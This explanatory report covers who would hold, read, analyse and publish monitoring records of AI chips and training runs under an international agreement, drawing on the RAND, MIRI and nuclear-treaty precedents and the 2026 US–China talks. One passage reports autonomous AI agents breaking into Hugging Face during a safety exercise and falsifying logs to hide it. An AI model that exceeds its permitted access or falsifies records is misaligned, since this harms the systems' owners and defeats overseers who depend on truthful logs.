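# International custody of AI compute monitoring data and split-key access

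## What AI data centre monitoring records contain and reveal

International custody of AI monitoring data means keeping records about the chips and computing jobs behind advanced AI under an agreement between states. Such an agreement would have to settle who stores the records and who controls access to them. Companies train and run the largest AI systems in data centres, which are buildings that house thousands of specialised processors (AI chips). "Compute" means the computing power of these chips. A state that wanted to check a rival's promise about AI would probably start with compute, because chips are physical objects that fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity. No agreement of this kind exists, so work on the subject relies on design proposals and on older regimes, chiefly those for nuclear material and nuclear tests.

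The monitored party is the state or company whose chips and jobs are examined. The verifier checks whether the monitored party is keeping the agreement. The custodian physically or legally holds the records, whether or not it can read them. One body can fill two of these roles. For example, a company that stores its own logs for later inspection is both monitored party and custodian.

An agreement on AI needs records because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much the same from a satellite as one that runs a chatbot. A model may also turn out to be dangerous months after training, and by then only a record can show how the company made it.

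*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed account of what such records would have to cover. It draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and had not been peer reviewed. The paper considers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips over several months, and divides the problem in two. For the uses that a party declares, the verifier must establish that the models and outputs were produced as the party claims and have the properties the rules require. The verifier must also establish that the declaration omits nothing large, whether unexplained work in a known data centre or an entire hidden data centre.

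The sensitivity of the records depends on the rule they are used to check. Baker and colleagues give the examples of a limit on the number of operations used to train a model and a limit on the model's score in a test for dangerous abilities. Chip counts and power readings help check the first limit, although they cannot by themselves distinguish one large training run from many small jobs. Checking the second requires running the model. The records needed for a treaty on models' abilities are therefore far more dangerous than those needed for a treaty on training compute.

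### The kinds of record and what a rival could learn

The simplest record is a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and address. Manufacturers and data centre operators would supply the entries, and inspectors could confirm them by reading serial numbers in the racks. A single entry reveals little, and a foreign intelligence service (a "rival service" from here on) can already find many large sites from satellite images. But the complete list would reveal the country's total computing capacity and provide targets for sabotage, and an address that matched no known company might well be a military site.

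Beijing would have reason to fear the disclosure of even a register, the most mundane kind of record, because it could also help the US enforce export controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. An American official with a Chinese register could search it for chips that had reached China in breach of such rules. An official with the customer list of a data centre in a third country could look for Chinese tenants.

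Telemetry is the automatic stream of readings from chips and buildings: how busy the chips are, how much power they draw, where they are. The chips' own management software produces some of it, and separate meters produce the rest. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, analog sensors such as power meters give an estimate of all the computing a site has done, and the verifier checks whether the declared jobs add up to that total. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% of their capacity:

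10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

A rival intelligence service can do the same calculation. From telemetry it could learn when a company began a big training run, how often the run broke down, and how much useful work the engineers got out of their hardware, which is a fair measure of their skill. It could also learn something from a jump in load at a government site during a military crisis. How much the records reveal depends on how often readings are taken. A monthly average of electricity use reveals little beyond the size of the operation, while thousands of readings per second can carry traces of the computation itself. A treaty text that refers only to "power data" therefore doesn't settle how much the records would reveal.

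Captures from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, are more revealing. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips working on it must constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues propose taps that both sides have vetted, with software that compares the traffic with the declared job. In many training set-ups, the traffic includes pieces of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Someone with a complete capture and enough skill to reassemble it might recover the model.

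Few custodians could store a complete capture, however. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example above sent data at 400 gigabits per second, one day's traffic would come to about 43 million terabytes. A workable scheme would have to keep only fingerprints or short extracts of the traffic, which would cost less to store and be less valuable to a thief. The extracts could still contain prompts, fragments of code or parts of the weights.

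Workload logs record which jobs ran, on which chips, with which models, code and data. The operator's software normally writes them. Baker and colleagues also consider security features inside the chips that would log traces of activity, which would offer the greatest transparency of any method they examine but would need secure chips from suppliers whom both sides could trust. A workload log can hold, or point to, several things of very different value:

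- Prompts, the questions and instructions that users type. They identify customers and what those customers worry about: a firm's planned merger, a patient's illness, an official's draft position for a negotiation.
- Training code. It contains the methods a laboratory has found by expensive trial and error, which a competitor could copy without having to buy the same number of chips.
- Training data. The selection and proportions are trade secrets, and the data may include personal or classified material.
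- Checkpoints, copies of the model's weights that engineers save at intervals during training. The last checkpoint is, for practical purposes, the finished model.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An intelligence service that stole the drive would have the trained model without paying to train it.

A verifier would ask for checkpoints because re-running part of a job is one of the better ways to catch a false declaration. The monitored party declares that a model went from checkpoint A to checkpoint B by training on certain data with certain code. The verifier takes A, the data and the code, repeats that stretch of training on chips it trusts, and compares the result with B, allowing for the small numerical differences that arise between runs. If the declaration was false, the result should not match. The check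 requires the files that the monitored party least wants to hand over. Baker and colleagues would therefore do this work on trusted clusters, small computing facilities that the parties secure jointly, so that the files need not go to the verifier's premises. They list building these clusters among the tasks still to do, along with developing tests for code and data that a cheat has designed to fool a partial re-run.

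Inspection records are what inspectors write, photograph or measure during a visit. Because the verifier's own staff produce them, disclosure could harm the verifier as well as the monitored party. The monitored party would worry about floor plans, cooling equipment, guard routines and the names of engineers whom a rival intelligence service might try to recruit. The verifier would worry about revealing its methods, since a file of inspectors' questions and suspicions would show a cheating party where to hide things. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower channels among their verification methods, and they discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by the state. A leak that identified a whistleblower could put that person in prison. It is hard to assign inspection records a single level of sensitivity because one folder may hold both a harmless photograph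 of a power meter and the name of an informant.

These records also reveal more together than separately. Someone with a list of addresses, a power curve and a company's public announcements may be able to work out which model a laboratory trained, where, and how soon its successor will be ready. A classification system that grades each file on its own would not account for this.

### Holding, reading, analysing and publishing

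Discussions of who should "have" monitoring data often run together four powers that an agreement can assign to four different bodies.

Holding a record means controlling the drive or paper it is stored on. A holder can lose the record, destroy it, or refuse to hand it over, all without understanding the contents. Jurisdiction matters as well as physical security, because a holder may have to obey the courts of the state where it is located.

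Reading a record means having access to its contents in intelligible form. Spies want this access, and it is hard to revoke because a reader who has copied a file still has the copy after the permission expires. An agreement can prevent a record's holder from reading it by requiring that the record be encrypted and the key given to someone else.

Analysing a record means drawing a conclusion from its contents, which takes more than access. An analyst needs to know what normal operation looks like to recognise a violation in a year of power data, and needs chips to run a checkpoint. States differ greatly in these resources, so an equal right to read would in practice give the United States or China much more than it would give a country with no AI laboratories. Software can also analyse a record that no person reads. For example, a program inside a trusted cluster could examine a checkpoint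 and send out only "within the limit" or "over the limit", which would give the verifier an answer without revealing the weights.

Publishing is the authority to announce a finding. A public finding of violation can lead to sanctions or end a treaty, and the body with this authority can also decide not to announce one.

The division matters because an objection to "international custody" may concern how the data is stored, analysed or published, and each calls for a different remedy. Suppose a foundation in a neutral country stores encrypted workload logs that it cannot read. When a dispute arises, a joint technical team can open a log, analyse it under guard and report to a council of member states, which alone may publish the findings. A spy inside the foundation would get only encrypted logs, while a spy on the technical team would get everything the team opens. A government with a veto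 in the council could block publication.

### The fear of tampering and the fear of theft

The monitored party may alter or withhold records. A company that stores its own logs can delete a job, change a date or omit one hall of the building. It can also refuse access. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal need not defeat verification, since an agreement could treat it as a presumed violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This helps less when the company offers a plausible excuse, such as a failed disk or a software error.

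AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, could tamper with logs just as people could. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal this by falsifying logs. An honest operator could therefore give a verifier a false log without knowing it. In such incidents, a log stored on machines the agents can reach is weak evidence, so it is better to have a copy that leaves those machines as soon as the software writes it.

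The monitored party, by contrast, worries that verification is a cover for espionage. It may suspect the inspectors, the country that made the network taps, or the custodian's staff. Baker and colleagues accept that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate information and power in few hands. Their remedies include vetting and constraining the taps and sensors, and leaving small-scale computing out of scope.

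The obvious way to reduce the risk of either tampering or theft increases the other risk. Copying records frequently to a vault abroad makes them hard to tamper with but creates another target for theft. Keeping records in the monitored party's building protects them better from a foreign intelligence service but lets that party rewrite them. Cryptography appeals to designers because it eases this trade-off in some cases, though not all.

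### Encryption, keys and hashes

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. A common key length is 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. An attacker will usually do better to steal the key or bribe someone who has it. Encryption therefore reduces the problem of guarding an archive to the smaller problem of guarding a key, and designers can divide that key among several parties so that using it requires their consent.

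Public-key encryption uses pairs of keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key can unlock it. A power meter inside a data centre could carry only the public key and lock each reading as it took it, so a thief who later broke open the meter could not unlock the earlier readings. Key pairs can also be used for digital signatures. The meter would sign each reading with a separate private key of its own, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the reading came from that meter and that nobody had changed it since.

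A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. One widely used method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is a single sentence or a two-terabyte checkpoint. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its SHA-256 fingerprint, or to build a second file with the same one. The monitored party can therefore keep a log and give the custodian only its fingerprint. If a dispute arises a year later, the monitored party produces the log and the verifier recalculates the fingerprint. Any difference from the custodian's copy shows that the log was altered.

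A fingerprint alone does not hide a file's contents if they are easy to guess. If the file holds only a chip count between zero and 100,000, a rival can quickly calculate the fingerprint of every possible count and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. The resulting fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment, fixes the file's contents without revealing them.

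A hash can show whether a record has changed since the hash was deposited, but not whether the record was accurate when it was created. If the operator logs the wrong job on Monday and deposits the hash that evening, the hash will continue to match the false entry. Confirming the record's original accuracy requires another source, such as power meter readings or an inspector.

Encryption ordinarily does not protect a file while it is in use, because the file must first be decrypted, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. A stronger cipher would not change this, so the proposals use jointly guarded clusters to let the verifier test a model.

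The size and arrival time of an encrypted file reveal information even to a custodian who cannot read it. For the two-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example, the custodian can divide the file size by two bytes per weight and infer that the model has a trillion weights. A common rule of thumb for models that use all their weights on every token (a word or a piece of one) is that training takes six operations per weight per token. If the custodian also has the telemetry from the earlier example, it can divide 3.1 × 10^25 operations by six trillion and conclude that the laboratory trained the model on about five trillion tokens. It would then know two of the main facts about the model's design without having a key. Padding files to a standard size would hide the number of weights but use more storage.

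### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose consent would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but on a much smaller subject than monitoring records. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 within their existing trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to open a channel for communication about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House described the same two outcomes but used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side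 would tell the other.

An incident channel runs into the same problem with records as a verification regime. Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need rules that oblige their own companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. He also said that the channel's durability would depend on how sensitive information is protected. To convince its rival that a break-in was an accident, a government would have to show what the agent did and who had instructed it. The natural evidence is the workload log, which would reveal the model's name, its prompts and perhaps the security hole the agent used.

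*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a commentary by the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, came closer to addressing records than either government's announcement did. The commentary, which cited people close to the negotiations, listed several matters for November: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. It argued that without notification, nobody could build up a file of past cases from which to learn how the risks develop, but it did not specify who would keep the file.

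The results made public in November were modest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit, and Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement, so the claim rests on Bessent's account. Neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A verifier would probably need records from inside military command systems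 to check such a promise properly, and neither country is likely to show the other those records.

The dialogue itself was to follow separately. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to take the stage") that it was set for 27 November and that preparations were going ahead within the trade talks. In December, however, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue at the summit. According to the same report, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, used a forum in Hong Kong to urge the two sides to put the mechanism into practice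 by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

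## National, bilateral and international holding of the records

Without a treaty, monitoring records stay with the companies and governments that already hold them. A treaty could leave them there, have two rivals exchange them, or move them to an international body. Following two records through each arrangement shows how they differ. One is the workload log of the 90-day training run on 10,000 chips from the earlier example. The other is a chip-location record, a single line that places a chip with a particular serial number in a particular building on a particular day.

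### Cloud providers and national regulators

Many AI companies rent their chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells access to them. The provider records who rented which chips and for how long for billing, and it knows where each chip is because it installed them. Records of chip rentals and locations therefore already exist, at least in rough form. The provider usually knows much less about the jobs run on the chips. The customer's engineers control the detailed part of the workload log, which covers the code, data and checkpoints, and they may encrypt it before storing it on the provider's machines.

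A regulator gets these records only if the law lets it demand them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, and to keep technical documentation that the Commission can request. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as the location and total computing power of large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under both schemes, the company keeps the original log and the regulator sees a report about it, so a regulator that never visits the site would struggle to notice if the log had been altered.

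National holding keeps every file in the country, but a foreign government has little reason to believe what the regulator reports. If a regulator in Beijing announced that no Chinese company had trained a forbidden model, Washington could not check the logs. A company can delete its log before the regulator copies it. A government that wants the model built can have both the company's and the regulator's copies destroyed, or leave a secret military site out of the location register. Beijing would have the same doubts about an American regulator. Each government would want some evidence that the other could not edit, such as satellite images or hashes deposited abroad.

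Records held nationally can also concern people in other countries. If a Brazilian start-up rents chips from an American cloud provider, its records are held by a company under US jurisdiction. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities with a valid legal order demand data the provider controls, even when the servers are abroad. American prosecutors could therefore obtain a log that the Brazilian regulator might have to request from the company.

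### Chips abroad and the Chip Security Act

A country that exports chips may want to know where they are after the sale. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smuggled computers containing its chips had reached China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any, and blamed a supply chain that he said was too complicated to track.

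The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). A House committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The House had passed its own defence bill in July, and the two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). On 3 December, Marketplace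 still described the chip measures as under consideration (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The tracking method determines who holds the location record. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several methods. Under periodic on-site audits, the auditor would write the record. If an American company that controls the chips instead certified that it had accounted for them all, the company would keep the list and the government might see only the certificate. The draft also allowed "pings" to a trusted server, which would give the server's operator a continuing stream of readings.

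A ping estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key stored inside it and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several servers can narrow the location to a region, though not to a building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count this imprecision as an advantage, since the method might reveal only a chip's general location. They see the private key as the method's main weakness. Someone who extracted it could move the chip to another country and have a different machine answer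 from the approved site.

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether it can do this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor their chips, and has confirmed that the tool can show which country the chips are in. In his prepared testimony for the December hearing, Huang presented the tool as a way to detect diversion (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by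 Congress over AI chip smuggling*).

As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have allowed the US Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. If pings were used to locate chips, the chipmaker or the server's operator would hold the raw readings, and the Commerce Department would hold whatever it collected from them. A data centre in Malaysia listed in these records could not control either copy or delete anything from it, and the Malaysian government would see only what the US government chose to share. The workload log would stay with the data centre and its customers, because the bill covers only location.

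The US government would also worry about leaving such records with a chipmaker. Senators questioned Huang about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation over possible smuggling. US intelligence reportedly identified her as a Chinese spy, an allegation that Beijing rejects and nobody has publicly proven. Huang said he did not believe it and had not shared sensitive information with her.

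China objected to tracking before any of these records existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked the company to explain the risks and submit documents. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

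Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer answer under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that any built-in remote control would be a weakness hackers could exploit. He also rejected the comparison with features that find a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them.

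A location ping does not need access to the data on a chip or the power to switch it off, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that Nvidia's closed software does nothing else, or that a later update will not add other functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause quoted there only bars anyone from reading the law as requiring a mechanism that could hinder the chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (software that stops a chip working outside a permitted area). A company could still add such a mechanism by choice, and Congress could require one later. Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify an operating licence before it connected. Tracking would then be part of a system for controlling the chip,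 which is close to what the Chinese regulator had alleged.

Records held by the exporting country help it enforce its own export rules, but they are a poor basis for an agreement between rivals. The United States would learn where its chips were abroad and would give no equivalent information in return. The records would also omit the chips that China designs and makes for itself.

### Bilateral exchange under New START

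The New START treaty, which entered into force in 2011 and limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, used a reciprocal exchange of records. Each government held its own records and a copy of the other's, and no third body held any. Every six months, each sent the other a database listing the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, bombers and launchers. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, much like a chip's serial number. Between these updates, the two sides notified each other of changes, such as a missile being moved, and they had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices by early 2023. The messages went directly between an office in Washington and one in Moscow. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year to check the entries.

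The parties also exchanged telemetry, the readings that a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side shared recordings from an equal number of launches, at most five a year, with the information needed to interpret them, and chose which of its own launches to include. Verifying the treaty's limits did not depend on telemetry, so this exchange mainly served openness. Under the earlier START I treaty of 1991, the two sides shared almost all their test telemetry, along with any equipment needed to play it back, and a classified side agreement covered site diagrams and coordinates, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

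New START's confidentiality terms barred either party from publishing coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams without the other's consent. Each could publish the overall totals and data about its own weapons. Russian officers could still study every American entry, which was the purpose of the exchange. Each government accepted this because it received the same information in return and the other's satellites could already see many of the sites.

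A chip-location record would fit this model fairly well. Each government would list its large data centres and the serial numbers of the chips inside them, and would send a notice when chips moved. The workload log fits badly because a log with a checkpoint attached would give a rival the finished AI model, whereas a missile's coordinates do not help a rival build the missile. A compromise based on the telemetry exchange would have each side open the logs of a few training runs a year. But if the monitored party picked the runs, as the launching side picked the missile tests, it would leave out any forbidden run.

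New START also shows how a bilateral exchange can end. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped providing the data. The United States withheld its half-yearly update in March, and from June it stopped sending telemetry and notices about the location and status of its missiles and launchers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the legal duty to exchange these records.

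Each side was left with its satellites and the copies it had already received. The copied missile data mattered little because it goes out of date as units move. But a model checkpoint stays usable for as long as someone keeps the file, although newer models may overtake it. A country that had exchanged full workload logs for three years before a breakdown would have given up far more than the United States or Russia did.

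### International proposals

Scher and Thiergart's study, cited above on location pings, assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, but write in their own names. They would have international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to confirm that none leave. They think inspections could begin immediately, whereas the vast majority of the methods they consider need years of research first. They would also monitor the factories, so that new chips do not disappear before anyone counts them. Following each chip from the factory to a data centre would in practice require a central register of production. Whoever held that register could notice when a country received far more chips than it had declared.

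Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" for workload logs, in which the data centre keeps the log and the verifier checks it, partly through the re-runs described earlier. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

That is a demanding standard. The 10,000 chips in the running example provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and at 40% of capacity each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations:

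10^24 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

A forbidden run would fit into about 3% of the site's time, so the verifier would have to account for about 97% of the log. A few days of missing records would be enough to hide a violation.

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted a full treaty built around that limit of 10^24 operations. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and receive the records. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

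National governments would send the chip-location record to the Technical Body. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of the chips in such clusters, listing their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve the move.

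The workload log would get more protection, at least at first. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the government concerned would report the planned run, including all the code and training data. Technical Body staff could examine this material under supervision, with their access logged and safeguards against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

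Other provisions undo much of this protection. The Technical Body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. Article X then requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. Read literally, this would send a French company's checkpoint to both Washington and Beijing, and an American company's to Beijing. Article X also requires the body to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. It does not establish whether these duties or the duty to share everything comes first. The draft's first ten articles, which contain the monitoring rules, give no other member a comparable right to the data, although the Council may share sensitive information with countries it invites to its discussions. Those articles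 also set no time limit on storage and assign nobody to delete records.

Scher and colleagues propose this design because they doubt that either power would rely on an international body's word. They want each to use its own intelligence services to check compliance. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but accept that risk because they think racing towards superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who thought this danger remote would probably reject the trade-off. Among existing bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps much of what it learns confidential, while the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) sends its monitoring data to all members.

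The draft also gives the two founding powers a way to avoid scrutiny. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. At declared facilities that are sensitive for national security, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and the verifier would rely more on automated methods. The Technical Body could hold complete records for smaller members but lack the most important records from China and the United States.

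### Inspection data from past treaties

Past treaties offer some evidence about which arrangement governments are likely to accept. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

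The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed the bilateral pattern. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference between bilateral and multilateral treaties to the number of parties. Two states can inspect each other, but a treaty with 100 members would have 4,950 pairs of states. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

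The percentages show what governments have been willing to sign. Going by them, an AI agreement between the United States and China alone would probably begin with each side's own inspectors. A treaty with many members would probably at least consider inspection by an organisation, although institutional inspectors appeared in slightly less than half of the multilateral cases.

These figures cannot show which arrangement works better, because they do not measure whether inspectors caught cheats or kept secrets. Treaties with different numbers of parties also tend to cover different subjects. Many of the bilateral treaties concerned American and Soviet missiles, which both militaries wanted to inspect for themselves. The IAEA uses many cameras and seals partly because nuclear material stays in known places for years, so its example does not prove that having an organisation leads to more remote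 monitoring. Several mechanisms come from the same treaty, so the 99 cases are less informative than 99 independent decisions would be. The article gives no counts behind its percentages, but 4.9% could be as few as 2 cases out of 41, and 47.4% as few as 9 out of 19. The figures also cover only who did the inspecting, not who kept the records afterwards.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues themselves point out that AI differs from the older cases. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and inspection rules would need constant revision as AI changed. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international custodian might therefore struggle to hire people who could understand a workload log, and the companies it monitored could easily hire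 away those it did recruit.

One proposal is for a new organisation that would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, because states have rarely been willing to accuse a violator with a powerful protector. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China must both agree to each inspection of a suspected site.

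In the table, the bilateral rows apply New START's method to AI records, and the international rows follow the MIRI draft.

| Arrangement | Record | Who collects it | Who stores it | Who can read it | Who can delete it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Workload log | AI company and cloud provider | The same companies; the regulator if it takes a copy | The companies; the regulator on legal demand | The companies or their government | A rival has no reason to believe the result |
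| National | Chip location | Cloud provider or other chip owner | The owner and perhaps the regulator | The owner and the regulator | The owner or its government | The government can leave out secret sites |
| Country of origin (Chip Security Act) | Workload log | Outside the bill's scope | The operator keeps it | The operator and its customers | The operator and its customers | The exporter learns where chips are but not what they do |
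| Country of origin (Chip Security Act) | Chip location | Chipmaker, auditor or server operator | The collector; the US government for what it obtains | The collector and the US government | Each holder, for its own copy | The host country gets nothing in return; a stolen key can fake a location |
| Bilateral | Workload log | Each state, from its own companies | Both states | Both states | Each state, for its own copy | The rival gains the model and keeps it after a breakdown |
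| Bilateral | Chip location | Each state, from its own companies | Both states | Both states | Each state, for its own copy | When one side stops sending data, so does the other |
| International | Workload log | The monitored state, with inspectors on site | The training site; the Technical Body for what it receives | Technical Body staff, the United States and China | No rule in Articles I–X | Checkpoints given to the Technical Body also go to both powers |
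| International | Chip location | The monitored state | The Technical Body, the United States and China | The same three | No rule in Articles I–X | Either power can veto an inspection of a suspected undeclared site |

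## How the IAEA handles confidential safeguards information

The IAEA, the nuclear agency in Vienna, receives detailed records of nuclear material from governments and may not show one government's records to another. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would have its custodian pass everything to Washington and Beijing.

The records serve "safeguards", the IAEA's checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all its nuclear material. Its agreement with the IAEA follows a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Most countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model (INFCIRC/540), which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Such protocols were in force for 144 states at the end of 2025, according to the IAEA (2026).

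### From the plant to Vienna

The company that runs a nuclear facility creates the first safeguards records. At a factory that makes reactor fuel, staff record the weight, enrichment (the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and date of each batch of uranium that arrives or leaves. They also keep operating records, such as how they calibrated the tanks and instruments. The company must keep all these records available for at least five years, and inspectors can examine them.

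From time to time the staff measure everything in the building. Suppose the factory starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships 350. The books then show 1,050 kilograms, but the staff find 1,048:

1,000 + 400 − 350 − 1,048 = 2 kilograms

The Agency calls these two kilograms "material unaccounted for". Measurement is never exact, so a small gap does not prove theft, and the Agency must give the limits of accuracy with the figure.

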